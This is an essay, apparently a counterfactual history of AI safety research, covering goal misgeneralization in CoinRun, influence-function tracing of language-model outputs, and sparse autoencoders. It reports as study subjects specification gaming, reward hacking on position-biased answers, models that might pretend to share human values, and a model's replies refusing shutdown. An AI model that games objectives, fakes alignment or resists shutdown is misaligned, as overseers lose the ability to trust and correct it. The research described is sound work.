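Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They wanted to know whether an agent that does well on its training levels also does well on new ones. They could answer this by varying the obstacles, so they didn't need to vary the coin's position.

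In 2020 Jacob Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI came closer with *Understanding RL Vision*. They examined which objects on the screen raised a trained CoinRun agent's estimate of future reward, and the agent seemed to value the coin. When Koch and Langosco applied the same tools to levels with a moved coin, the coin generally no longer raised the estimate. In one run that they followed from beginning to end, the estimate rose far more when the agent was about to reach the right-hand wall. The OpenAI team had examined the agent fairly carefully, but only with the coin in its usual place beside the wall.

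Replying to the post, Hilton pointed out that Koch and Langosco had taken an agent trained on the original CoinRun and examined it in levels based on a slightly different later version, so the switch might explain some of the change. But he had "no doubt" that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level. He praised the experiments as clear and careful, and did not claim that OpenAI had already known.

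The missing experiment would have taken little compute. Each of Langosco and colleagues' training runs took about 30 hours on a single GPU, and OpenAI already had agents it could have tested on altered levels without new training. The obstacle was that nobody at OpenAI had published a question the experiment would answer.

### DeepMind had the question

DeepMind's safety researchers were studying a much closer question. In 2017 they released the AI safety gridworlds, a set of small test environments that covered changes between training and testing, among other problems. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna, who worked on the gridworlds, began a public list of examples of specification gaming, in which a system satisfies its literal objective in a way its designers did not intend. She and eight co-authors described the problem in a DeepMind article in 2020.

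In a well-known OpenAI example, an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to circle around hitting targets and never finished the race, because the game gave points for targets. The designers had chosen the wrong objective, and the agent scored highly on it. The CoinRun agent's designers rewarded exactly what they wanted, but its score fell when they moved the coin.

In 2018 Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and DeepMind's safety team published a scheme that distinguishes what designers want, the objective they build into the system, and the objective that best describes what the system does. Specification gaming comes from a gap between what designers want and the objective they build in. Shah and colleagues later used the scheme to locate goal misgeneralization in the gap between the built-in objective and the system's behavior.

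People collecting cases of specification gaming would probably not have found this one by accident. They notice systems that earn a high score by doing something absurd. An agent that runs past a moved coin earns a low score, and a researcher who sees a low score in a changed environment will usually conclude that the agent didn't generalize, which was an ordinary finding at the time. The researcher would have had to watch the agent play to notice that it was still pursuing something. But Krakovna's team would easily have recognized such a case if a colleague had brought it to them, which is more or less what later happened.

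### What DeepMind published in 2022

The paper by Shah and colleagues appeared in October 2022, seventeen months after the outside team's preprint. All seven authors worked at DeepMind. In the introduction, they credit Hubinger's and Langosco's teams with suggesting that a system can pursue an unintended goal even when its objective is correct, and say that Langosco's team demonstrated this in three environments. In an appendix, they repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level.

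They claimed a broader definition and a wider range of examples as new. Under their definition, a model is capable of a task in some setting if its developers could quickly tune it to perform the task well there, for example by changing its prompt. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the model has the capabilities it needs for the intended goal in the new setting, but its behavior fits a different goal. This excludes cases in which the agent could not have done what its designers wanted, which the earlier definition allowed. The definition also applies to systems not trained by reinforcement learning, including language models.

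| Example | Intended goal | Goal the system pursued | Origin of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid game with monsters | Collect apples and avoid monsters | Collect apples and shields | Made for the paper |
| Grid game with trees | Chop trees sustainably | Chop trees as fast as possible | Made for the paper |
| Arithmetic with unknowns | Compute the answer with few questions | Ask a question, then compute | DeepMind's Gopher language model |
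| Learning from a partner | Visit the rewarding places in order | Imitate the partner | DeepMind's MEDAL-ADR agent |
| Answering questions | Be helpful, truthful and harmless | Be informative, even when harmful | OpenAI's InstructGPT |

Gopher already existed, but the team designed the test that exposed its goal misgeneralization. The prompt contained ten worked examples, each with two unknown quantities. When the team then gave the model a sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it tended to ask for the value of 6 before answering. The team was unsure whether InstructGPT belonged in its table of examples. The model gave detailed advice on shoplifting, but OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so they might have approved of that answer during training.

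The MEDAL-ADR agent is the most relevant example for judging what DeepMind would have found alone. Another team at the company had trained it to visit colored spheres in a particular order, often alongside a partner that already knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. When researchers swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it too and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though its observations showed throughout that it was losing points.

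The team that built the agent published its work in March 2022. It had noticed that the agent followed bad partners and suggested training it with a wider range of partners, the same remedy that had worked for CoinRun. Ed Hughes, a member of the team, later pointed out the case to Shah and colleagues, who classed it as a failure found "in the wild" because nobody had designed the system to show it.

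### Whether DeepMind needed the outside result

Several facts suggest that DeepMind would have found goal misgeneralization independently. Four of the 2022 paper's seven authors, including Krakovna, had already worked on the neighboring problem in the 2020 article. The MEDAL-ADR team had come across a striking example in its own agent, apparently without looking for it. DeepMind also had direct access to the original idea through Vladimir Mikulik, who co-wrote both Hubinger's 2019 paper and DeepMind's 2020 article. Mikulik had also written separately in 2019 about the distinction between robust capabilities and robust objectives, on which the 2021 experiments rest.

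Rohin Shah's role is evidence on both sides. The 2021 preprint thanks him and Hubinger for guidance throughout the project, and he was working at DeepMind by the time it appeared. Shah, who was later an author of DeepMind's paper, therefore understood the problem well enough to advise the outside team, and DeepMind could learn of the result before most people. But Shah had not done the experiment. In a comment on the LessWrong announcement, he wrote that he was glad the experiments had "finally been run", which suggests he thought somebody should have run them already.

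The record from before 2021 is the best evidence that the labs depended on the outsiders. From the end of 2018, anyone at OpenAI could have moved the coin, and from 2019, anyone at DeepMind could have built Barnett's game. People at both labs knew enough to see what might happen, or worked with people who did. The most likely reason they didn't run these experiments is that researchers who already believed in the problem saw little to learn from a toy example, and those who didn't believe in it had no reason to build one. A team of relative newcomers with a few months and a small budget was better placed to do the work than a senior researcher with other projects.

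The structure of the 2022 paper also depends on the 2021 paper. Shah and colleagues defined goal misgeneralization by contrast with Langosco's definition and presented their examples as extensions of three published ones. Without the 2021 paper, DeepMind would have had to provide the first clear demonstration itself, probably using something like CoinRun.

The seventeen-month gap is a poor measure of how long DeepMind would have taken on its own, because it now had some reason to wait until it had something different to add. The conference paper used DeepMind's term, so DeepMind had already made progress by the summer of 2022.

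### How researchers use the idea now

Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, and two co-authors helped make goal misgeneralization part of the standard account of how advanced AI might go wrong. According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), they argued that making a system's skills more robust without also ensuring that it has the right goal could make outcomes worse, because the system would pursue the wrong goal more skillfully. Ordinary training maximizes an agent's average reward over a fixed set of situations, so rare ones have little effect on what it learns. The 2025 paper proposes minimizing the agent's largest shortfall from the best possible score in any situation. This method gave promising results but did not prevent goal misgeneralization in every case.

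Recent work has extended the idea to language models, which the labs now sell. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a model trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. The model learned to favor the answer's position over its content, much as the CoinRun agent learned to favor the end of the level. The paper uses the moved coin as its standard example and credits Langosco's team with introducing the phenomenon in reinforcement learning. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) credits both teams and treats goal misgeneralization as related to the broad misbehavior that can follow narrow fine-tuning.

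This later use is evidence about how replaceable the 2021 result was. CoinRun is still the example people usually give, even though DeepMind's paper had more varied examples and a more general definition. Another team might have published an equally memorable example, but the MEDAL-ADR agent would have been harder to explain, because readers have to understand its partner, the order of the spheres and the penalties before the failure makes sense.

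### How much earlier the demonstration came

The chance that someone else would have done the experiment can be roughly estimated from how long nobody did. About a year and a half passed between Barnett's proposal and the preprint, and Langosco and colleagues knew of no earlier demonstration. If the chance had been 20% a month, the probability of a gap that long would have been about 2%. At 10% a month it would have been 15%, and at 5% it would have been 40%. A monthly chance of 5–10% therefore fits this gap reasonably well, and implies that someone else would have taken ten to twenty months from May 2021, on average, to do the experiment.

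DeepMind's publication dates suggest the same period. The MEDAL-ADR paper came out ten months after the preprint, and the paper by Shah and colleagues seventeen months after it. Neither date reliably shows when DeepMind would have found the result on its own, because the outside result was public by then and Shah had known of it from the start. His involvement could have helped DeepMind recognize sooner that the MEDAL-ADR agent's behavior was an example of a general problem. Without the preprint, DeepMind might have seen the behavior only as a flaw to fix with more varied training.

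However, the chance that a lab would produce the demonstration in any given month was probably rising. DeepMind had more people who cared about the problem in 2022 than in 2019, and agents were becoming capable enough to fail in interesting ways without anyone setting up the failure. The academic demonstration seems to have come ten months to two years before a lab would have produced one, with the middle of that range more likely than either end. DeepMind would have been the most likely lab to produce it. OpenAI had better tools for the work, but published nothing that suggests it was heading in that direction.

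This estimate assumes that the 2019 paper by Hubinger et al. still existed. Nearly everyone who might have replaced the 2021 team had learned to look for the failure from that paper or the discussion around it. DeepMind's 2018 scheme could accommodate the idea but did not lead its researchers to publish a demonstration. If the 2019 paper had not existed either, the labs would probably have taken at least another year, and perhaps several, to distinguish this failure from the other ways an agent can perform badly in a new environment.

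## Tracing outputs back to training data

Training data attribution estimates which training examples most affected a given model output. Some of the people who invented its tools brought it to Anthropic, whereas the labs got goal misgeneralization from an experiment that outsiders had already finished. In August 2023, Anthropic published an attribution study of language models led by three University of Toronto researchers. The largest model in the study was more than a hundred times bigger than any that researchers had examined this way before.

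Developers want attribution because an output rarely shows where it came from. If a chatbot objects to being shut down, it may be repeating a passage from its training text, imitating robots in science fiction, or reasoning in a way that nobody intended. The objection looks the same in each case, but some of these causes should worry a developer much more than others.

### What an influence function estimates

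The most direct way to measure a training example's effect is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the two models' answers. Doing this for millions of examples would take too much compute. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) used a method from statistics to estimate how the trained model would change if one example counted very slightly more. For a change that small, calculus gives an approximate answer without retraining.

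Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make its average error on the training examples as small as possible. Researchers call the error on one example its loss. If θ stands for the trained parameters, *f* for the output of interest and *L*(*z*) for the loss on training example *z*, the formula is:

influence of *z* on *f* = −∇*f*(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇*L*(*z*, θ)

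The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last term is the gradient of the example's loss, which lists, for each parameter, how much the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. Training on the example pushes the parameters in the opposite direction, hence the minus sign. H is the Hessian, a table of how the average loss curves for every pair of parameters. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the push into a movement of the parameters. The movement is small in directions where it would sharply raise the loss on the other training examples, and large where it would barely change that loss. The first term is the gradient of the output, which converts the movement into a change in what the model does.

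In a model with a single parameter, if the example's gradient is −2, the curvature is 4, and the output rises by 3 for each unit increase in the parameter, the influence is −3 × ¼ × −2, or 1.5. Adding another copy of the example to a training set of a million would raise the output by about 1.5 millionths. If the other examples constrained the parameter ten times more strongly, so that the curvature was 40, the influence would be 0.15.

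### A matrix too large to invert

Inverting H is a simple division for a model with one parameter, but it is impossible for a model with billions, because H has an entry for every pair of parameters. For 52 billion parameters, H has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, which would fill roughly eleven billion terabytes. The work of inverting a matrix also grows with the cube of its size.

Koh and Liang avoided computing H in full, because the formula needs only the product of H⁻¹ and one gradient. They approximated that product through a long series of small corrections. Each correction takes about as much computation as a gradient, an accurate answer can take thousands of corrections, and the series must be repeated for each output. This was practical for the small image classifiers they studied, but not for a large language model.

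K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, replaces the huge table with much smaller ones. Martens and Grosse developed it at the University of Toronto to speed up training, since a training program that knows how the loss curves can take better steps (*Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, 2015). Each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by a grid of weights. K-FAC ignores the interactions between layers, which leaves a separate block of the table for each layer. The gradient for a weight is the weight's input multiplied by an error signal at its output. If the inputs and error signals vary independently, K-FAC can reconstruct each block from two tables, one describing how the inputs vary together and the other describing how the error signals do.

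A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of the Hessian has a trillion entries. K-FAC's two tables have only a million entries each, and inverting them gives the inverse of the whole block.

The independence assumption is not quite true, and EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, partly reduces the resulting error. K-FAC's tables determine a set of directions, each a combination of weights, and how sharply the loss curves along each one. *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (George, Laurent and colleagues, 2018) keeps the directions but measures the curvature along each of them separately. In the example above, this adds a million numbers to store. The paper proves that EK-FAC is never a worse approximation than K-FAC by a standard measure of error. This work, too, was meant to speed up training. Once someone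 has computed these tables for a model, each new question about its outputs needs only a few ordinary matrix multiplications.

### The university line

Frank Hampel described influence functions in 1974, in work on statistical methods that tolerate bad data. Statisticians used influence functions for decades to find the data points that most affected a fitted model. According to Koh and Liang, machine learning researchers had made little use of them by 2017. The closest earlier work Koh and Liang knew of was a 2016 paper on a simpler class of models.

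The method soon had problems with neural networks. The formula assumes that training has found the single best setting of the parameters, but a neural network usually has many equally good settings, and developers often stop training before reaching any of them. Other researchers compared the estimates with the results of retraining, found a poor match and called influence functions fragile.

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022), by a team from Toronto and MIT, separated the mismatch between influence estimates and actual retraining into five parts. Three of them caused most of it, and none of the three is an error in the calculation. First, retraining from scratch can arrive at a different but equally good model. Second, researchers usually add a constant to the Hessian so that it has an inverse, which keeps the estimate close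 to the existing parameters. Third, when developers have stopped training early, some of the change after retraining comes from the extra training instead of the missing example.

Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity: how a finished model would change if it learned slightly more or less from one example while its other predictions and its parameters stayed close to their current values. They called this quantity the proximal Bregman response function. Researchers can compute it directly for a small model and use the result to check fast methods.

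An MIT team used a stricter test in *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023). They trained models on random subsets of the data and checked whether each attribution method could predict what those models would do. Methods that retrain thousands of models do well on this test but need too much computation for large models. The TRAK method matched them while running 100 to 1,000 times faster. Influence functions did badly. TRAK treats the network as a much simpler model, for which statisticians already had a formula, and compresses the gradients by random projection so that they fit in memory. The largest language model in the paper had 300 million parameters.

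### Google's own line

Google researchers had been working on the same problem since at least 2020. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu et al., 2020) introduced TracIn, which doesn't need the Hessian. Developers usually save copies of a model at intervals during training. For each copy, TracIn compares the gradient for a training example with the gradient for the output, and it adds up the results. An example scores highly if learning from it moved the parameters in a direction that also improved the output.

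The team tested TracIn on an image classifier after giving 10% of the training images wrong labels. More than 80% of the wrong labels were in the top fifth of TracIn's ranking, compared with less than half for Koh and Liang's method and one other method. The comparison covered only the network's last layer because the Hessian for the whole model required too much computation.

In December 2021 a second Google team, with no authors in common with the first, returned to using the Hessian in *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues). Their method found the few directions in which the loss curves most sharply and ignored the rest. It was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than Koh and Liang's procedure and worked on models with up to 300 million parameters, trained on as many as 100 million examples. In 2024 *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model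 Pretraining*, by Chang and colleagues at Google, extended attribution to a language model's full pretraining corpus, the text it learns from before any fine-tuning.

Google had a commercial reason to fund this work. Companies collect training data from the web or pay people to label it, and both sources contain mistakes. Schioppa and colleagues wanted developers to trace bad predictions to the examples that caused them and then fix the data. A company whose products depend on such data would probably have kept funding the work whatever universities did.

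But both of the earlier Google papers build on Stanford's. Pruthi and colleagues borrowed their mislabeling test partly from Koh and Liang, and knew of only two earlier methods for finding influential examples in deep learning. Schioppa and colleagues present their method as a faster way to compute Koh and Liang's quantity. Google's record is therefore evidence that it worked independently of Toronto, but not of Stanford.

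### Anthropic's study

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, examined four models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. For each prompt and reply, they searched for the training passages that most increased the probability of that reply. They used EK-FAC to estimate the curvature of the training loss, and limited the influence calculation to the multilayer perceptron layers, which contain most of a language model's parameters.

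Even with a faster way to handle curvature, the team still faced the problem of computing a gradient for every training passage. Doing that for the whole corpus would have taken as much computation as training the model, and the team would have had to repeat it for each question. One solution was to shortlist the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the question. This was quick, but it missed the passages that interested the team most, which matter despite having few words in common with the reply. The other solution was to compress the gradients of many questions until hundreds fitted in memory, so that a single pass through the training data covered all of them. The team estimated that 5 million passages would be enough for most questions, and it scanned at least 10 million.

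The team checked the estimates against the proximal Bregman response function on small networks and on the 810-million-parameter model. EK-FAC was about as accurate as the slow procedure from 2017 and more accurate than comparing gradients without curvature.

The passages that most influenced a model changed with its size. The team looked for passages that made a model more likely to refuse consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the top passages shared phrases such as "continue existing" but were otherwise unrelated to the question. One was about bishops after the American Revolution. For the largest model, the top passage was a science fiction scene in which a spaceship's crew say goodbye to a lonely computer called Hal, and the next described a man dying of thirst in a desert. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* adds that when the team translated the question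 into Korean and Turkish, the same English passages had much more influence in the larger models.

Several other findings bear on whether models merely recite their training text:

- In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the question.
- No single passage among the eight questions plotted had an influence above 1, the level at which one more copy would multiply the reply's probability by about 2.7. The replies therefore came from many passages together.
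- When a model played a role, the influential passages mostly described or showed similar behavior, which suggests imitation.
- A passage had almost no influence if the phrases related to the reply came before those related to the prompt.

The last result surprised the team, since the larger models were otherwise generalizing in sophisticated ways.

Grosse and colleagues acknowledged several limits. They studied four models before fine-tuning, the stage at which a company turns a language model into an assistant, and none was the model behind Anthropic's commercial chatbot. They searched only part of the training text. They also noted that their check showed how well EK-FAC matched the proximal Bregman response function, but not how well that function captured what happens in training.

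### Which parts came from universities

The study's citations make its debts unusually easy to list, although citations can mislead in other cases.

| Part of the study | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Influence formula | Koh and Liang, Stanford, adapting older statistics |
| K-FAC | Martens and Grosse, Toronto |
| EK-FAC | George and colleagues, Mila in Montreal, with two authors at Facebook AI Research |
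| Standard for checking accuracy | Bae and colleagues, Toronto and MIT |
| Shortlist of passages by shared words | Ordinary search-engine technique |
| Fitting EK-FAC to large language models | New in the study |
| Compressing questions and batching them | New in the study |
| Models, training text and computing power | Anthropic |

Nearly all the mathematics came from outside the lab, but the engineering, the materials and some of the questions came from inside. The study's introduction mentions that a model could merely pretend to share human values. It credits this idea to work by Evan Hubinger, a co-author of the study whose 2019 paper motivated the CoinRun experiment. The team thought this very unlikely in the models of the time, but nobody at Google had used attribution to investigate it.

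### When the inventor comes too

Roger Grosse, Juhan Bae and Cem Anil are the first three of the 17 authors. A footnote credits them equally as the core research contributors and gives their affiliation as the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, a research institute there. Grosse co-invented K-FAC, and he and Bae both co-wrote the 2022 paper that supplied the study's standard of accuracy. They had probably combined eigenvalue correction with another use of K-FAC as early as *Eigenvalue Corrected Noisy Natural Gradient* (2018), which seems to be the 2018 paper by Bae that the study cites.

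In the previous two cases, lab researchers joined an outside team after it had published its main result. Here, outsiders led a project that a lab published. If the study is classified by its publisher, it is a lab result and shows that Anthropic could produce such work. A course page, Bau Lab's *Importance of training data points*, describes it as joint work by Anthropic and the University of Toronto, which seems fairer. Neither label settles what would have happened otherwise, because that depends on what one imagines removing.

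If only the collaboration had not happened, and the three researchers had stayed in Toronto with their ideas, they would probably have tried EK-FAC on whatever models they could get. This was feasible, since *Usable XAI* (2024) repeated the method on open models with up to 13 billion parameters about seven months after Anthropic's paper. But it fine-tuned those models first and traced their outputs to the fine-tuning text. A university team in 2023 would have struggled to find a 52-billion-parameter model along with its training text. The mathematics would have appeared on time, but the findings about scale would have come later or in a weaker form.

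Suppose instead that the earlier Toronto and Montreal papers disappear, and Anthropic hires whoever remains. The company would then have models and questions but not the method. I would call the idea academic in this sense, because the lab's contribution came last and depended on the earlier work. A lab that hires an inventor gets the idea, but the hire doesn't show that the lab could have come up with it.

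### Would a lab have built it without them?

Google's record suggests that some lab would have scaled up some form of attribution. Before Anthropic's study, two separate Google teams had published methods that don't need K-FAC, TracIn and a 2021 method, and a third team followed in 2024. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) sorts the ways of scaling influence functions into approximating the Hessian, compressing gradients, and following the course of training. Google researchers had worked on the first and third, and Schioppa and colleagues had also tried random compression as a baseline before MIT built TRAK around it.

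The version that Anthropic published, however, used EK-FAC, which George and colleagues had made public in 2018 but no one had used for influence functions until Grosse and colleagues did five years later. Schioppa and colleagues did not mention K-FAC when they reviewed existing techniques for reducing the computation that influence functions require. Specialists in faster training knew about K-FAC, and specialists in attribution knew about Koh and Liang, but Grosse and Bae were among the few people who worked on both.

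Anthropic had shown interest in the general problem but had done little parallel work on this approach. Its interpretability researchers had been reverse-engineering small circuits inside models, which the company describes as working from the bottom up. Attribution instead started with the model's behavior.

*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) compared EK-FAC with the 2021 Google approach on a language model with fewer than two million parameters. Google's approach gave poor estimates and needed about 120 times as much computation for each pair of examples. The comparison may exaggerate the gap for larger models, since the test model was so small and the team was extending EK-FAC. Still, a lab that had only the 2021 method would have had a harder time scaling to a model with 52 billion parameters.

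K-FAC was well known, however. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) calls it arguably one of the most prominent curvature approximations in deep learning, and by 2023 other researchers had already applied it to language models with 110 million parameters to speed up training. Somebody else could have noticed that the same tables could be used for attribution, though the five-year wait suggests that this might have taken a while.

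### The method since 2023

Outside researchers have since taken up several of the extensions Anthropic said it wanted. The 2025 paper on multi-stage influence traces a fine-tuned model's behavior back to its pretraining text, which the 2023 study could not do. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses influence functions to find the training text behind particular components inside a model, then changes the data to test whether that text was responsible. Grosse and Bae have also continued this work. The references in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) include two later papers they wrote together, one on valuing data at the scale of large language models and one on approximating the course of training.

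The tools have also become easier to obtain. Lucia Quirke and colleagues released Bergson, an open-source attribution library, in 2026, and *dattri-LLM* (2026) introduced another designed for large language models. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) takes a different approach, nudging a model towards and away from its own output, then ranking training examples by how much their loss changes.

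Two 2026 papers give reasons to doubt these estimates. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the training examples. *Under the Influence* raises the possibility that in work on pretraining data, including Google's 2024 paper, a passage may score highly because of a feature that often occurs alongside the one under study. Earlier evaluations did not explicitly check for this. The same doubt applies to Anthropic's shutdown example, since Hal's farewell scene is also a polite dialogue between people and a machine, which could account for its high score.

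*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) proposes judging attribution by whether it improves decisions about what to train on, and argues that its special value lies in explaining why some data helps. Anthropic's study was meant to explain, so this test does not count against it directly. But a method that only weakly predicts the effects of real interventions is less useful to a lab, so getting it early is also less valuable.

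### How much time the toolkit saved

Google's 2024 paper, which appeared fourteen months after Anthropic's, is the best available but imperfect guide to how soon Google would have done this work without Anthropic's paper. Chang and colleagues cite Grosse and colleagues, so they may have moved faster because they knew attribution worked on large models. Anthropic's paper might also have slowed them, by making it less worthwhile to publish a simple scaling-up of the 2021 method. Google's earlier pace suggests that fourteen months is not wildly wrong. Its first two papers were 22 months apart, and its next large step came 34 months after that.

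Without K-FAC, EK-FAC and the 2022 paper on what influence functions measure, a frontier lab would probably have published work tracing the outputs of a language model with billions of parameters back to its training data one to three years later than August 2023. Google would most likely have done it, using a less accurate estimate of curvature and focusing more on cleaning data than on why a model might object to being shut down. If the Toronto researchers had published those papers but stayed in Toronto, the delay would have been shorter, perhaps six months to a year and a half, because a lab could still have used their work.

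If Koh and Liang's paper were also removed, the wait would be longer. Influence functions had been in the statistics literature for over forty years, and somebody would eventually have applied them to neural networks, but TracIn came nearly three years after Koh and Liang's paper, even though the idea was public. Adding one or two years for the loss of that paper gives a lead time of two to five years for the academic work as a whole.

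## Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are a tool for reading a model's internal activity. An outside team published the method for language models in mid-September 2023, and Anthropic published a larger study using the same method on 4 October. Nobody could have completed Anthropic's study in three weeks, so the company was clearly well into the work before the outside paper appeared. This case therefore requires less guessing about what a lab would have done alone.

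### One neuron, many concepts

A language model contains layers of simple units called neurons, which become more or less active depending on the text. A model would be easier to understand if each neuron stood for one concept, but many neurons respond to several. In a small model that Anthropic studied, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts, or features, than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. With two neurons, for example, a model could store three features as three directions 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active at a time, the direction of the activity shows which one it is. If all three could be active together in any mixture, two numbers would not be enough to separate them. Superposition and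 any method for undoing it therefore depend on features being sparse, meaning that few are active at any moment.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activity of a finished model. Let **x** be the list of activity levels in one layer at one point in a text. The autoencoder computes a strength *c* for each of its features, sets negative strengths to zero, and adds up the features' directions in proportion to their strengths. The sum is its reconstruction, **x̂**. Training tries to minimize:

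loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + α · Σ|*c*|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, which pushes the network to use only a few of them. Researchers choose α to set the balance between the two. The penalty also makes the network underestimate feature strengths. Suppose a single feature has to reproduce the number 2, and α is 1. A strength of 2 gives no error but a penalty of 2, for a loss of 2. A strength of 1.5 gives a squared error of 0.25 and a penalty of 1.5, for a loss of 1.75, which is the minimum.

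### How the two projects began

Sparse autoencoders are based on dictionary learning, which describes each data point as a combination of a few entries from a learned list. Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed in 1997 that the brain's visual cortex might do something similar. In March 2021, Olshausen and three colleagues applied dictionary learning to a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models (Yun, Chen and colleagues, *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*). They found interpretable features, but fewer than the model had dimensions, so they were not trying to undo superposition.

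Anthropic made superposition a research problem in September 2022. Its researchers built tiny models to watch it arise in, and they proposed three ways of dealing with it: train models without superposition, use dictionary learning to extract the features from an ordinary model, or combine the two.

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge at Conjecture, an AI safety company, took up dictionary learning within three months. Their December 2022 report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, first tested the method on artificial data generated from features they had chosen. A simple autoencoder with a sparsity penalty recovered those features, which slightly surprised them. Their results on a small language model were much harder to interpret, but they published the work anyway, as an interim report, so that others could start using the method.

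Anthropic's interpretability team was still undecided about sparse autoencoders the following spring. In *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, it wrote that it was now concentrating on dictionary learning and building the infrastructure for a large-scale investigation. It saw several reasons to prefer the kind of autoencoder that Sharkey and colleagues had used, but had found it more fragile and more sensitive to its settings than standard dictionary learning.

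### Two papers three weeks apart

The outside team that published in September had five members, with affiliations including the nonprofit EleutherAI, the training program MATS and the research organization Apollo Research. Lee Sharkey, lead author of the interim report, supervised the project. The team's paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023), used existing open models and little computing power. Anthropic's paper, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), used a much smaller model but far more data.

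| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pythia-70M (6 layers) and Pythia-410M (24 layers) | One-layer model trained for the study |
| Main target | Residual stream, which carries information between layers | Multilayer perceptron layer, with 512 neurons |
| Data points for training the autoencoder | 5–50 million | 8 billion |
| Number of features, relative to the layer's size | 0.5 to 8 times | 1 to 256 times |
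| Features that stopped activating | Left alone | Reset during training |

Cunningham and colleagues scored their features with an automated test that OpenAI had published in May. GPT-4 was given passages that activated a feature and described what they had in common. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activity on other passages, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The autoencoder's features scored far higher than individual neurons, random directions and the results of two standard statistical techniques, but the advantage shrank in deeper layers and almost disappeared in the last one. The team could also change how a model completed sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to" by editing fewer features than a standard technique required.

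The method lost a lot of information. When the team replaced the activity in one layer of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. Training also worked poorly on multilayer perceptron layers, where many features never activated.

Bricken and colleagues worked on that kind of layer and examined individual features in more depth. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the model's training text but 81% of the text that activated the feature. When the team held the feature at a high value, the model began writing in Arabic script. The team also trained a second model from a different random starting point. The median correlation between a feature and its closest match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Features split as the autoencoder grew. An autoencoder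 with 512 features had one for base64, a way of encoding data as text, while one with 4,096 features had three.

The two papers therefore share a method and a main conclusion, but each covers something the other lacks. Cunningham and colleagues showed that the method worked on models with many layers. Bricken and colleagues, who had studied only a one-layer model, cited this as a reason to think their own results would generalize.

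### How independent the teams were

In Anthropic's paper, Bricken and colleagues describe the outside project as a "parallel investigation" motivated by Anthropic's 2022 work. They credit Sharkey and colleagues for focusing on the autoencoder, which Anthropic was exploring as only one of several approaches. Three days after Anthropic published, a co-author of the September paper wrote in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* (2023) that both teams had followed the lead of the interim report, though he didn't know how directly it had inspired Anthropic. He thought both teams had been pleasantly surprised to find the other doing similar work. A reader replied that this was a case of multiple discovery, in which no single team is essential.

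The teams worked in parallel but were in regular contact. The interim report thanks Trenton Bricken, who became the first author of Anthropic's paper. Sharkey and colleagues then commented on Anthropic's work before the May update. According to *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, a post outside researchers published in June 2023, Bricken had by then repeated the interim report's experiment on artificial data. The September paper thanks Adam Jermyn, one of Anthropic's core contributors, for feedback on an earlier version. Anthropic therefore knew roughly what the outside team had found before the paper was public.

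These exchanges probably influenced which method Anthropic chose. By October, Bricken and colleagues had tried several classic dictionary learning methods and decided against them, partly because these methods might find features that the model itself could not use, and partly because autoencoders work better with very large datasets. The May update had already raised the same kind of worry about classic methods and pointed to the interim report's autoencoder as the alternative. But the exchanges could not have given Anthropic its result. Its team trained 90 autoencoders and built an interface for browsing their features, and the May update shows that it was already building the infrastructure.

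The outside researchers depended on the labs at least as much as the labs depended on them. Sharkey and colleagues built on Anthropic's account of superposition, and Cunningham and colleagues built on Sharkey's report. OpenAI supplied the automated test that Cunningham's team used and the model credits to run it, and several OpenAI researchers discussed the experiments with the team.

### Weeks for the paper, months for the idea

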